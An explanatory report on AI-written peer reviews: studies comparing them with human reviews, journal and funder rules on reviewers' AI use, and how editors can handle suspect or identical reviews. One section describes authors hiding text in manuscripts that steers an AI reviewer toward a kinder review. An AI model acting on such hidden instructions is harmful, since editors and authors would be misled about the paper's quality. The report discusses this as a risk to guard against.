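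Authors often complain that AI reviews ask for things the paper already contains. In this test, paid experts who had agreed to read the whole paper misdescribed it more often than the AI did. However, the test would not count a request for a pointless extra analysis as an error, because such a request contradicts nothing in the manuscript.

### Scientists as judges

Kim and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, using judges who knew the subject and read the paper. The team gave 45 scientists papers from their own subfields, 82 papers in all. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews. They first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they decided whether it mattered, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

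A reviewer based on GPT-5.2 had a combined score of 60.0 percent across all three questions, compared with 48.2 percent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Reviewers based on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated human. All three AI reviewers scored higher than the lowest-rated human on every question.

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. Twenty-six percent of their points concerned issues that no human reviewer of the paper had raised.

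The set-up may have helped the AI reviewers, which were limited to five points per paper and supported each with quotations. The human reviewers had written ordinary journal reviews, with no reason to quote the paper or leave out small suggestions. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), where part of the team works, also reports a comparison of whole reviews, which was much closer. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best-rated human on 48.6 percent of the papers.

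### Authors and reviewers as judges

The largest trial took place at AAAI's 2026 conference, where each paper received a labelled AI review as well as at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, by Biswas and colleagues, reports that the organisers generated all 22,977 AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper.

The organisers had found that a single request to a chatbot didn't produce good reviews, so they built a system that examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The finished review contained no score or recommendation.

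Authors and committee members filled out 5,834 questionnaires, each rating statements about one review on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria and worse on the other three. The table shows the five largest advantages and the three disadvantages.

| Criterion | AI rating minus human rating |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
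| Suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Overall thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Contains technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Of the respondents, 53.9 percent found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 percent did not. In 320 written comments, the most frequent complaint was that the AI reviews assessed novelty, significance and impact poorly. Respondents also often complained of nitpicking and excessive length.

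Committee members had usually read the papers for their own reviews, which makes their answers especially informative. Of those asked, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8 percent said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

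The survey has some weaknesses. Respondents knew which review was the AI's, and the people who ran the survey had built the AI system. Authors returned only 575 questionnaires about the conference's almost 23,000 AI reviews. People with strong feelings for or against AI were probably more likely to answer.

Li cites a different study, by Lemberger and colleagues (2026), in which authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. Those exceptions fit what authors have said about suspected AI reviews, which tend to be well written even when the criticism is poor.

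### Two medical journals, two answers

King and Worthington also cite two recent studies of journal manuscripts with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors scored reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which ones came from AI. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of the seven criteria.

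Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. The *BMJ Open* study examined the points the reviews contained, while in the cardiology study editors judged the reviews' quality. An editor may reasonably give high marks to a clear, well-organised review that raises fewer distinct points. The models may also differ in ability, and two editors at one journal can't represent editors in general.

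### Errors planted on purpose

Some researchers avoid the problem of choosing a judge by putting known errors into papers and counting how many a reviewer finds. This gives a definite answer for each error, although another model, or sometimes a person, still has to decide whether a comment in the review matches it.

Hamroun had four models review 200 published articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Two of the models were commercial, and anyone could download and run the other two. Of their 800 reviews, 605 (75.6 percent) recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw suited to the field in each article, and the models found between 17.0 and 60.5 percent of the flaws.

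Hamroun treats the harsh recommendations as a failing, since the articles had already passed review at demanding journals. This argument is only partly convincing, because another human reviewer might also have wanted more changes, and no human reviewers read the same articles for comparison. The more serious problem is that one model made a harsh recommendation for all 200 articles, which doesn't help an editor tell a strong paper from a weak one.

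The AAAI organisers ran a similar test on papers from their previous conference, with 783 planted errors. A single request to a model identified 42.9 percent of the errors, while the full system identified 63.9 percent. The gap was widest for errors in a paper's story, such as how it defines its problem, where the rate rose from 35.3 to 67.3 percent. Both approaches did worst on significance errors, at 26.0 and 44.8 percent. One of the system's stages found 53.2 percent of these, so the final review left out some errors the system had already found.

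In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Another commercial tool caught 57 at about $50 per paper, while the best general-purpose model cost about 30 cents. Claude Opus 4.8, which never lost an overall comparison in King and Worthington's study, caught 52, so a review can be better than a good expert's and still miss about half of the errors in a paper.

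Human reviewers miss many errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 percent of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors, and short training helped only a little.

| Test | Reviewer | Planted errors found |
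|---|---|---|
| Litvak, 10 psychology papers | Eleven AI set-ups | 30% to 71% |
| Hamroun, 200 journal articles | Four models | 17.0% to 60.5% |
| AAAI, 783 altered conference papers | One request to a model | 42.9% |
| AAAI, the same papers | Five-stage system | 63.9% |
| Trial with ten major errors | 203 people | About 33% |
| Trial with nine major errors | 522 people | About 29% |

These rates don't show whether people or models are better at finding errors, because the researchers chose how hard the errors were to find. Models found the errors in Litvak's first set so easily that he had to make a harder one. A fair comparison would give people and models the same altered papers. Li mentions a 2026 study, posted on medRxiv, a site for medical papers awaiting peer review, in which researchers planted errors in reports of clinical trials and compared whether people or models found more.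 Li agrees that AI is good at finding errors, but argues that this exercise has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences.

Counting the errors a reviewer finds also rewards commenting on everything. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. Most must have been about something other than the planted errors, and nobody checked whether they were right. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) therefore distinguishes leaving out a serious problem from making a serious allegation that the reviewer should have dropped or narrowed. A reviewer who lists more objections will miss fewer serious problems but may make more of these allegations.

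Kim and colleagues' comparison of three public AI reviewing tools, including their own, shows how much this matters to authors. The team compared the tools using an automatic test based on its scientists' ratings.

| Tool | Points per review | Share that were sound | Sound points | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
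| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The last two columns follow from the others. The longest reviews contained the most useful criticism, but an author would also have had to deal with about eight points that were wrong, trivial or poorly supported. An author looking for advice on a draft might accept that, since ignoring a bad suggestion takes almost no effort. At a journal, the author would have to answer each of those points politely.

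Tests with planted errors also cover only part of a reviewer's job. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that counts false alarms as well as errors found, but includes only faults with a definite answer, such as a wrong calculation or a citation that doesn't support the claim. It leaves out novelty, significance, missing controls and whether the experiments are adequate. Suspected AI reviews most often complain about missing controls and inadequate experiments, so a high score on this test would not show that those complaints are justified.

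### Manuscripts written to mislead the reviewer

The papers in these tests were not written to influence an AI reviewer, but some authors might try to do so. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports how easily AI reviewing tools can go wrong. A language model receives both its instructions and the manuscript as text, and does not reliably keep the two apart. Words in a manuscript can therefore change the review even if a human reader would never see them.

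ICML's trap for reviewers relied on this weakness, and an author could use the same weakness to get a kinder review. AAAI's respondents also worried that authors would start writing papers to suit an AI reviewer's preferences instead of doing better science.

Human reviewers can be influenced too, for instance by a famous name or university on the first page. But one reviewer's bias affects only the papers that person reviews, while a trick that works on a popular model would work wherever reviewers use that model. A tool's accuracy on honest papers may not predict its accuracy on dishonest ones.

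### Are the judges biased?

Li mainly objects that King and Worthington used one AI model to judge another's reviews, and AI models make similar judgments. The judging model may favor the wording of AI reviews, or it may give weight to the same features as the AI reviewer, such as a long list of technical points.

King and Worthington tested the effect of wording by having Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style without changing the arguments. The rewritten reviews still never won, and their average rating fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. The AI reviews also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. In 416 further comparisons, Claude and GPT took turns as reviewer and judge, and the AI reviews won more than 90 percent whichever model judged.

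These checks make it unlikely that style or length explains the result. They can't rule out preferences that AI models share, because every judge in these checks was an AI model. If Claude and GPT both overrate statistical detail, swapping them would not reveal it. The check for wrong statements is better evidence because it depends much less on taste. The former editors' choices also help, although they cover only ten papers.

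Li also objects that the editors compared the reviews without reading the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so they could not judge the scientific depth. The objection is strong because an AI-written review can look precise to someone who doesn't check it. Dolan reports that in a later test, GPT-5.5 was given the full manuscripts and still chose the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. This answers the objection for the AI judge, but it still applies to the editors' judgments.

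Kim and colleagues' study provides a better answer because its judges were scientists who knew the subfield. They also rated the best AI reviewer above the best human one, though by a much smaller margin. They found more incorrect criticisms in the AI reviews than in the best human reviews, whereas King and Worthington found fewer in the AI reviews. Kim and colleagues' scientists could count a criticism as incorrect if it reflected a misunderstanding of how their field works, while King and Worthington counted only statements that the manuscript contradicted. King and Worthington also used a newer Claude model and did not limit their comparison to the best human reviewer of each paper.

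*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects further criticisms from other researchers: almost all of the papers were quantitative, a language model had produced the criteria for comparing the reviews, and the former editors were probably not experts in the papers' subjects. The criticism of the criteria does not affect the overall ranking, which GPT-5.5 based on the two reviews alone. The shortage of qualitative papers is more important. King and Worthington included some purely qualitative studies, but if there were only a few, the result shows little about reviewing history or ethnography. Erz does not dispute that models review well, and uses them to find remaining problems in papers before colleagues see them.

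Authors may have a different bias, toward reviews that ask less of them. Li concedes that this could distort any study in which authors judge the reviews, but argues that a long review that misses the central scientific issues is much worse for authors than a demanding one that finds them.

At AAAI, this bias probably raised the AI reviews' ratings. They came without a score, so authors had less reason to resent them than a human review that recommended rejection. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But resentment can't fully explain the preference. Authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough, and committee members favoured them despite having no paper of their own at stake in the reviews they rated.

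In Lemberger and colleagues' study, the same bias could have worked against the AI if it asked for more work. An author's preference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much work each reviewer requested and whether the author had to do it.

### Why the results conflict

Studies of "AI reviews" have tested very different things. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the research, includes a study in which reviews by GPT-4, a model from 2023, were as helpful as human ones on average but varied more. Another study in the survey found AI reviews generally less useful than human ones. Those findings may have been right about the models of the time, but they can't show how well a model from late 2026 reviews a paper.

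How people use a model also matters. In the AAAI test, a five-stage system found about 50% more errors than a single request did. Web access turned Claude's narrow advantage on sources into a complete one. But King and Worthington's simpler version, with no tools and only the experts' guidelines, still made about a third as many wrong statements as the human experts. A strong model can therefore produce an accurate review from a single request if the request is detailed and includes the whole paper.

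A hurried reviewer may do none of this and instead paste the text, without the figures, into a free chatbot with a one-line request for a review. An editor who receives the result usually can't tell which model wrote it or what the reviewer asked for. Hamroun's four models differed by more than 40 percentage points in the share of flaws they found, so the choice of model alone could determine whether the review is useful.

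The human reviews differ just as much. King and Worthington compared AI with well-paid experts, which makes the AI's success more impressive. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who edits the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, thinks the right comparison is with the typical reviewer, whom Turner describes as tired, overburdened and working for free. An AI review might be better than the report a paper would otherwise have got, even if it is worse than the best one possible.

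The studies also test different parts of reviewing. Finding a wrong calculation mostly requires reading the manuscript closely, and a model can read page 40 as closely as page 1. In *ai reviewer* (2026), a researcher describes giving AI agents a paper that had already been through many rounds of human review. The agents reran an analysis that probably nobody had tried to rerun before, although its data had been public for nine years. The researcher calls the agents' review by far the best technical review the paper ever had, but found the human reviewers strong on the paper's value, impact and philosophical side.

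Judging a paper's importance requires a view of what other researchers will find useful. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tests this judgment on finance and accounting papers. The model's verdict helped predict which papers journals would publish, and memorized outcomes don't seem to explain the result. When the researchers asked whether each paper had been published, the model answered that it did not know for 90 percent of them.

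For 41 accounting papers, the model's correctness scores predicted publication in one of the field's top three journals within two years, while its originality and significance scores did not. The sample is small, but the result fits the complaints at AAAI. The same study cites an analysis of ICLR 2026 by Baumann and colleagues, in which a model's scores predicted acceptance less well than human scores did.

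When editors ask reviewers how important a paper is, they want to know how the field will receive it, and so far people seem to predict that better than models do. A journal's decision is an imperfect measure of importance, though, and a model that disagrees with the editors may occasionally be right.

King and Worthington's study did not test how well reviewers judge whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a given standard. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on those questions. Turner concludes that the results support using AI to improve papers, but that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor with human reviewers.

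### The missing test in an ordinary journal cycle

No study has yet measured what happens when AI-written reviews go through a normal journal process. Li searched for one with the help of two AI models and found none among the roughly 20 papers that turned up. At AAAI, authors could reply to the AI review but did not have to answer it point by point. King and Worthington say they did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

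The same criticism can affect an author quite differently depending on whether he has to act on it. Bloom gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it earlier. He could choose which suggestions to follow. If the same review had come from the journal, he might have had to run both studies or persuade the editor that they were unnecessary.

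A journal could test this by randomly assigning manuscripts to human or AI-written reviews and requiring authors to answer every point in either case. Researchers would record how long authors spent on revisions, how many objections were mistaken, and whether the conclusions changed. Experts who did not know which kind of review a paper had received could compare the original and revised versions.

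Li expects authors to think less of AI reviews once they have to answer all of them. That seems likely if the reviews contain dozens of minor points, but less so with four or five good ones.

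## What do journals forbid, and what can they do about a suspect review?

Nearly every large publisher forbids reviewers from pasting a manuscript into a public chatbot or letting a language model make their judgments. Most also ask reviewers to disclose AI help beyond a spelling check. Publishers disagree about whether reviewers may use secure AI tools and how much a model may contribute to the criticism. An editor who suspects that a reviewer has broken the rules needs much less evidence to set the review aside than to accuse the reviewer.

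### The rules in late 2026

The table compares four sets of rules for reviewers. Elsevier's come from *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026. Springer Nature's come from *Springer Nature journal policies* (August 2026) and *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*. The third set is IOP Publishing's policy, and the fourth covers the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (*JCI*) and its sister journal *JCI Insight*. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) restated the *JCI* rules on 16 November.

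| | Putting the manuscript into an AI tool | What AI may help with | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | Forbidden, even in a private tool | The report's language and structure, and background literature searches | The tool and its purpose, except for spelling and grammar checks |
| Springer Nature | Forbidden in public or unsecured tools; limited use in secure ones may be acceptable | Supporting the review, without taking over critique or judgment | Any AI use |
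| IOP Publishing | Forbidden | Correcting, clarifying or translating the reviewer's own report | Language editing and translation |
| *JCI* and *JCI Insight* | Forbidden | Nothing | Does not arise |

PLOS and Wiley let reviewers use AI to edit or translate their own comments, while *Science* forbids generative AI in peer review altogether, according to *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (2025) by Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS. RST Journal lists PLOS among the publishers that forbid reviewers from uploading manuscripts to AI tools. Wiley forbids this too, according to UKSG's *New Wiley guidelines for researchers on responsible AI use*.

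Lo Vecchio notes that the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) wants reviewers to declare any AI use to everyone concerned. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now is the time for AI in peer review* (2026) criticizes COPE for not yet giving reviewers clear, practical guidance on what they can and can't do. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) leaves the decision to each journal. Its *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires reviewers to follow the journal's stated policy or ask permission before using AI.

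Funders also have rules for grant reviewers. The US National Institutes of Health has forbidden them since June 2023 to use generative AI to analyse an application or write a critique, according to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, a briefing by the consultancy Ankura. The reason is again confidentiality. An application contains plans for research that nobody has done yet, which may be even more tempting to copy than a finished paper.

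Guidelines in South Korea ban hidden prompts and restrict the use of AI, according to a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) of 26 September. A hidden prompt is an instruction to a language model that human readers can't see.

On 12 November, more than 100 university presses in 26 countries signed a charter committing them to keep human judgment central when they use AI and to prioritize rigorous peer review. Blake (2026) points out in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* that the presses still have no way to verify the human judgment.

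### Why reviewers may not upload the manuscript

A chatbot company may store what its users upload, including any patient data or unpatented ideas in a manuscript, and train later models on it.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the worry with two disputes from September 2026. A mathematician alleged that OpenAI may have exploited his group's work in solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and a biologist who had long used Claude questioned the basis of Anthropic's discovery of a group of enzymes. Both companies deny relying on the researchers' work. Researchers are nervous because of disputes like these, but neither involved a manuscript under review, so neither is evidence that a reviewer's upload has ever leaked.

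The confidentiality argument is strong against free public chatbots but weaker against what Elsevier calls private tools, which do not retain, reuse, share or learn from what users submit. Elsevier also forbids uploading manuscripts to private tools, because the reviewer would still be sharing unpublished research with an outside system. Springer Nature has relaxed its rule. In *AI use by peer reviewers*, it previously asked reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools while it explored providing safe ones. It now says that limited use of manuscript content in a secure tool may be acceptable if the reviewer checks how the tool handles data.

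Elsevier's rule is hard to follow strictly. Reviewers may polish their reports in a private AI tool but may not enter any information from the manuscript, and a useful report is full of such information. Elsevier used to avoid this problem by forbidding reviewers to put even their own reports into an AI tool, a rule that Universiti Malaysia Terengganu's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies* reproduces. Under the new rule, a reviewer can safely ask for help with the tone of a general remark, but not with a paragraph that discusses an unpublished result.

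Jackson and colleagues, the *JCI* editors, reject even a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer. They argue that the manuscript could influence what the tool produces later, when the reviewer uses it for their own research. That could happen if the tool draws on saved conversations, but a model doesn't normally change when it processes a file. The reviewer will remember the paper in any case, and journals have always had to trust reviewers not to exploit it. The editors' better argument is that a journal cannot verify which kind of tool a reviewer used.

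That objection doesn't apply when the publisher supplies the tool. The publisher already has the manuscript, knows what software the reviewer is using and can keep a record. Hoch defends in-house tools on similar grounds, arguing that a journal can keep confidential text out of the training data that affects other users' results. Elsevier gives its editors private AI tools for finding reviewers and spotting duplicate submissions. Panda (2026), in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, reports that Elsevier is also working on AI support for reviewers. Frontiers has launched an in-house platform for reviewers, according to Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*. IOP Publishing has suggested building tools into the reviewing software, where editors could monitor them.

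Authors would still have to trust the publisher and any company that runs the model for it. The *JCI* editors acknowledge the same problem with Proofig AI, their image-checking software, whose maker has assured them that the data stay private. Still, confidentiality only justifies limiting reviewers to tools the publisher has vetted. A publisher that supplies such a tool needs a different reason to stop reviewers from asking it what is wrong with the paper.

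Editors and reviewers can also breach confidentiality by running a text through an AI detector. Springer Nature warns that some detectors, including paid university versions, may keep uploaded text and train on it. Talbot (2025), in *Ethics Clinic*, reports a case in which a reviewer suspected that AI had written part of a manuscript and uploaded it to an open detector. Springer Nature treats reviews as confidential too, so an editor should read a detector's terms before pasting in a suspect review.

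### Why the judgment has to be the reviewer's own

Elsevier explains that AI may generate incorrect, incomplete or biased conclusions. This argument was stronger a few years ago, before the best models could find technical faults about as well as experts, and human reviewers also make mistakes. The *JCI* editors give a reason that would hold even if models made no mistakes. They invite a particular expert because they want that person's opinion, based on firsthand experience. If they wanted an AI review, they could generate one themselves, and they would know that AI had written it.

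Publishers find it harder to define when getting help from AI becomes delegating the review to it. Springer Nature sorts AI use into green, amber and red. Polishing or translating a report is green, and delegating peer review to a language model is red. Amber covers cases where AI "contributes to reasoning or critique", which Springer Nature permits if a person stays in control, checks the output and discloses the use.

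Suppose a geneticist is reviewing a paper that uses an unfamiliar statistical test, and asks a secure AI tool whether the test was suitable. Springer Nature gives "recommending statistical tests" as an example of amber use, so a reviewer who checks the answer and discloses the help could probably defend doing this. However, Springer Nature also tells reviewers not to delegate critique to AI, and an editor might reasonably object if the reviewer couldn't explain the point. The *JCI* editors forbid reviewers from turning to AI for parts of a study outside their expertise, since they don't expect any reviewer to be an expert in all of it.

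### Why reviewers should disclose their use of AI

An editor who knows how a reviewer used AI can decide how much weight to give the review and what to ask about it. Elsevier wants reviewers to disclose their AI use in the comments to the authors, so that the authors see it too.

Disclosure depends on reviewers' honesty, and someone who has already broken the rule on uploading has good reason to stay silent. Fewer than 1 in 100 reviewers at the JAMA Network's journals declared using AI. RST Journal reports that at 13 journals of one medical publisher, reviewers who disclosed AI use took about as long as the others and received similar quality ratings from editors. Reviewers may therefore have little to fear from disclosing AI use, although those who disclose it may be more careful than those who hide it.

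### What an editor can do about two identical reviews

Editors have little advice written for this situation. *Death of a reviewer or death of peer review integrity* remarks that what happens when a reviewer secretly uses AI has received far less attention than authors' use of it. COPE's flowcharts on manipulated peer review predate ChatGPT and deal mostly with doubtful reviewer identities, but several of their steps also apply to two identical reviews.

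The editor should first hold the decision. COPE's *What to do if you suspect peer review manipulation* (2018) tells editors to suspend the review process if a reviewer's name seems legitimate but the email address is suspicious. Two identical reviews are reason enough to pause, which the editor can do without accusing anyone and which may delay the authors by only a few days. The editor should also withhold the reviews from the authors, who might otherwise start running analyses that no expert thought necessary.

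Next, the journal's office can check the original files and upload records to rule out a technical duplicate. If it finds only one upload, the match is probably an office error, and the other reviewer can resend the real report. Two uploads from two accounts make such an error unlikely.

The editor can then compare the two accounts, including who suggested each reviewer, which email address each reviewer used, and when each report arrived. A webmail address is weak evidence on its own, since many real academics use one. COPE's *How to recognise potential manipulation of the peer review process* (2017) advises that such signs often indicate a problem only in combination. If the authors suggested both reviewers, both used unfamiliar webmail addresses, and both reports arrived within an hour of each other, the editor has good grounds to suspect that one person controls both accounts.

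The editor can check a reviewer's identity by writing to an address from an independent source, such as a university's staff page. COPE's *Peer review manipulation suspected during the peer review process* (2018) suggests asking the person named as the reviewer whether they also use the address in the journal's records and whether they can describe the manuscript. If that person has never heard of the paper, the reviewer account is almost certainly fake.

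If both reviewers are real people, the editor can search their past reviews for the same text. Finding it in reports on other manuscripts would suggest a template. A single journal may have only a few reports by each reviewer, so the editor may need the publisher's help to search more widely. Springer Nature tells editors to contact the publisher anyway if a case involves a breach of integrity or policy.

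The editor can write to both reviewers separately on the same day and ask the same neutral questions: how they prepared the report, whether another person or any software contributed, and whether they could say a little more about their main objection. Opening with an accusation about ChatGPT would invite a denial and could miss an innocent explanation, such as a shared draft. An admission, or an earlier draft that shows who wrote the text, is sufficient evidence. Reviewers are busy volunteers, so a failure to reply proves nothing, but it leaves the editor with a report that nobody will vouch for.

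The editor can decide what to do with the reviews even if it remains unclear why they match. If one reviewer can show their own draft and the other has no explanation, the editor can keep the report from the reviewer with the draft. If two colleagues wrote a report together, the editor should count it as one opinion. If neither reviewer can explain the match, the editor should discard both reports. The editor can discard a report if they seriously doubt that it is the independent opinion of the person who agreed to write it. They can still check a point from a discarded report and, if it is right, raise it under their own name.

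When choosing a replacement reviewer, the editor should avoid anyone the authors suggested and close colleagues of the first two reviewers. The new reviewer shouldn't see the discarded reports. If the editor discards both reports, the paper needs two new reviewers, and the authors may have to wait weeks or months longer.

The editor should explain the delay to the authors, and can say that the journal could not confirm that two reports were independent and is replacing them. Most evidence would not justify blaming AI. Authors who already have the reports also need to know which points they can ignore. If a reviewer admits uploading the manuscript to an AI tool, the editor should tell the authors which tool it was, because they may have a patent application or patients' data to protect.

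The editor's last step is to record or report the reviewer. An editor needs no further proof to note in the journal's files that two reports matched and how the reviewers answered. Before excluding someone from reviewing, an editor should have an admission or records that leave no plausible innocent explanation. Reporting the reviewer to their employer is even more serious because it can start a formal misconduct case.

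### What counts as proof of misconduct

Schaefer, Phillips and Folliard explain in *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived* that US regulations define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, whether in doing research or reviewing it. A reviewer who passed off a colleague's report as their own might meet this definition. Secretly using a language model could break a journal's rules without being misconduct in this sense. Ankura explains that even an invented reference may not count, because the definition of fabrication concerns data or results.

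The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US Public Health Service, published guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. ORI expects institutions not to rely on AI detectors alone to prove misconduct. According to Ankura, a detector's result can start an inquiry, but the institution must then look for support in records, witness testimony and other evidence. It must show that the person departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not.

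A detector's flag can meet that standard on its own if most flagged reviews are AI-written, as in the earlier example, where 65 percent were. But an institution that relied on such flags would accuse many innocent reviewers, so ORI is right to want other evidence.

ORI's guidance is for universities and other research institutions, and it doesn't prevent a journal from discarding a review on weaker evidence. An editor who might report a reviewer should keep the original files, upload records and emails. Ankura warns that other evidence may be in chat histories or on personal devices, where investigators could have trouble recovering it.

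### What journals and conferences have done

Lo Vecchio's dispute was with *mediAzioni*, a journal affiliated with the University of Bologna. In mid-December 2023, the guest editors sent Lo Vecchio the two suspected reviews and called the article suitable for publication after significant changes. Within a day, Lo Vecchio told them of the suspicion and sent questions for the reviewers and line-by-line comments on their reports, then wrote to the editors-in-chief on 21 December.

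Over the next two months of correspondence, the journal denied any ethical breach. Lo Vecchio withdrew the article and emailed an appeal to every member of the scientific board. Lo Vecchio also alerted everyone who had taken part in the conference behind the special issue, but none of them reported doubts about their own reviews.

The journal's final answer, on 22 February 2024, included replies from both reviewers but no details of its investigation. The editors refused to identify the reviewers and said the journal was "not the proper place to conduct a dispute on this issue". This was a weak answer, because only the journal could question the reviewers or look at their earlier reports. Lo Vecchio couldn't take the case to COPE, because the journal followed COPE's recommendations but wasn't a member.

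The journal had reasons to be cautious. It had promised its reviewers anonymity, AI detectors were unreliable at the time, and it had given authors no AI policy when they submitted their articles. The public account of the dispute also comes from Lo Vecchio.

Times Higher Education's *Elsevier journal under fire over ‘AI-generated’ review comments* (2025) reports that the energy-policy researcher Keith Baker waited nearly two years for *Heliyon*, an Elsevier journal, to reject his paper. The rejection came with long instructions for improving the paper's statistical analysis, but the paper contained no statistics. An editor could easily have checked Baker's objection and thrown out the comments without deciding whether a chatbot had written them.

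Conferences have imposed much harsher penalties. ICML, for example, rejected 497 papers from reviewers caught in its trap. The organisers of ICLR 2026 warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews could also have their own papers rejected.

Conferences can make such threats because many of their reviewers have submitted papers to the same event. The penalty also falls on co-authors, who may have known nothing about the review. A journal usually has less power over its reviewers. It can stop inviting them, but this is a weak punishment because the work is unpaid.

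### What an author can ask for

An author with a suspect review can reasonably ask the editor to put specific questions to the reviewer and to give a date for an answer. Lo Vecchio would now request a detailed investigation plan within 72 hours and, if none arrived, go to the full scientific board within days instead of after six weeks. Three days is short for an editor who also does research, but any editor can acknowledge the complaint and set a date in that time.

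The author should send evidence with the complaint. Lo Vecchio recommends including a comparison with reviews that several models generate from the same paper. An editor can act more quickly on a list of the review's factual errors, with the page that refutes each one. The author can then ask to leave those points unanswered or for a new reviewer, even if nobody finds out who wrote the review.

Lo Vecchio also wants journals to put authors in direct contact with reviewers as soon as a dispute arises. That goes too far for a journal that has promised anonymity, since any author who receives a harsh review could claim to suspect AI. The editor can pass questions and answers between the author and the reviewer without revealing the reviewer's name.

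Before they submit, authors can also ask about the journal's policy and, if the editor agrees, add a note to the manuscript that forbids reviewers to give it to a language model. A writer in Stuff, a South African technology site, argues that authors have a right to know about AI in peer review and to opt out. If the publisher runs the AI tool, it can switch the tool off for that manuscript, but an opt-out would do little to stop a reviewer who is already ignoring a ban.

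### Can journals enforce their rules?

Critics of strict rules argue that reviewers ignore them. Most researchers in the Frontiers survey had used AI in peer review, "often against guidance" according to the headline of Briefly's summary. Frontiers released its own guidance in April 2026, which Library Learning Space (2026) describes as a move beyond "allowed / not allowed" rules. The Scholarly Kitchen argues that a patchwork of policies makes AI use less consistent and less transparent without slowing it. RST Journal makes a similar argument based on the cancer journals, where a ban reduced detected AI use only briefly.

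But bans do have some effect, as ICML found when it compared its two rules. Although many people evidently broke the ban or came close to breaking it, others changed how they worked.

How well a journal can enforce a rule also depends on what the rule forbids. A good detector can catch most fully AI-written reviews, but an editor has almost no chance of catching someone who uploads a manuscript for a summary and then writes the review unaided. Journals have always had similar trouble catching reviewers who steal ideas from manuscripts, and they still forbid stealing them. But a widely ignored rule puts honest reviewers at a disadvantage and gives the others a reason not to disclose what they did.

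Some critics want editors to reject suspect reviews without waiting for proof. The author in Stuff holds journals and editors responsible for flagging reviewers who misuse AI. Lo Vecchio considered both reports tainted as a whole, because an author can't tell which points came from a person. On that view, an editor with a strong suspicion should be free to discard the entire review. Editors can already overrule any reviewer. Discarding a genuine review wastes one volunteer's work and delays the paper, but keeping a worthless one could set the authors back months.

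Editors may wrongly suspect reviewers, especially those who use AI to improve their English. Lo Vecchio suggests letting reviewers write in whatever language they prefer, which would reduce their need for a chatbot. An editor who favours a paper might also use a vague suspicion of AI to discard a critical review. To guard against that, a journal could require a written reason, a second editor's agreement and a replacement review before any decision.

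RST Journal avoids part of the problem by having its staff flag generic reviews, whether or not they suspect AI. The staff check whether each comment refers to specific data, methods or claims in the manuscript. An editor who discards a generic review can show the reviewer which sentences would fit any paper, without having to prove who wrote them. This check would miss a detailed, accurate review that a model wrote. The authors might find such a review useful, but the editor would still be relying on a model's opinion under an expert's name.

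## How do AI-written reviews strain peer review, and what might relieve it?

Journals were short of reviewers before ChatGPT, and the number of manuscripts has since grown faster than the number of people willing to review them. An AI-written review makes the shortage worse if the editor has to check it, discard it and find someone else. A good one may save an expert several hours. Of the remedies editors and researchers have proposed, AI feedback on human reviews has the best evidence, which comes from a large randomised trial at a conference.

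### More manuscripts, fewer willing reviewers

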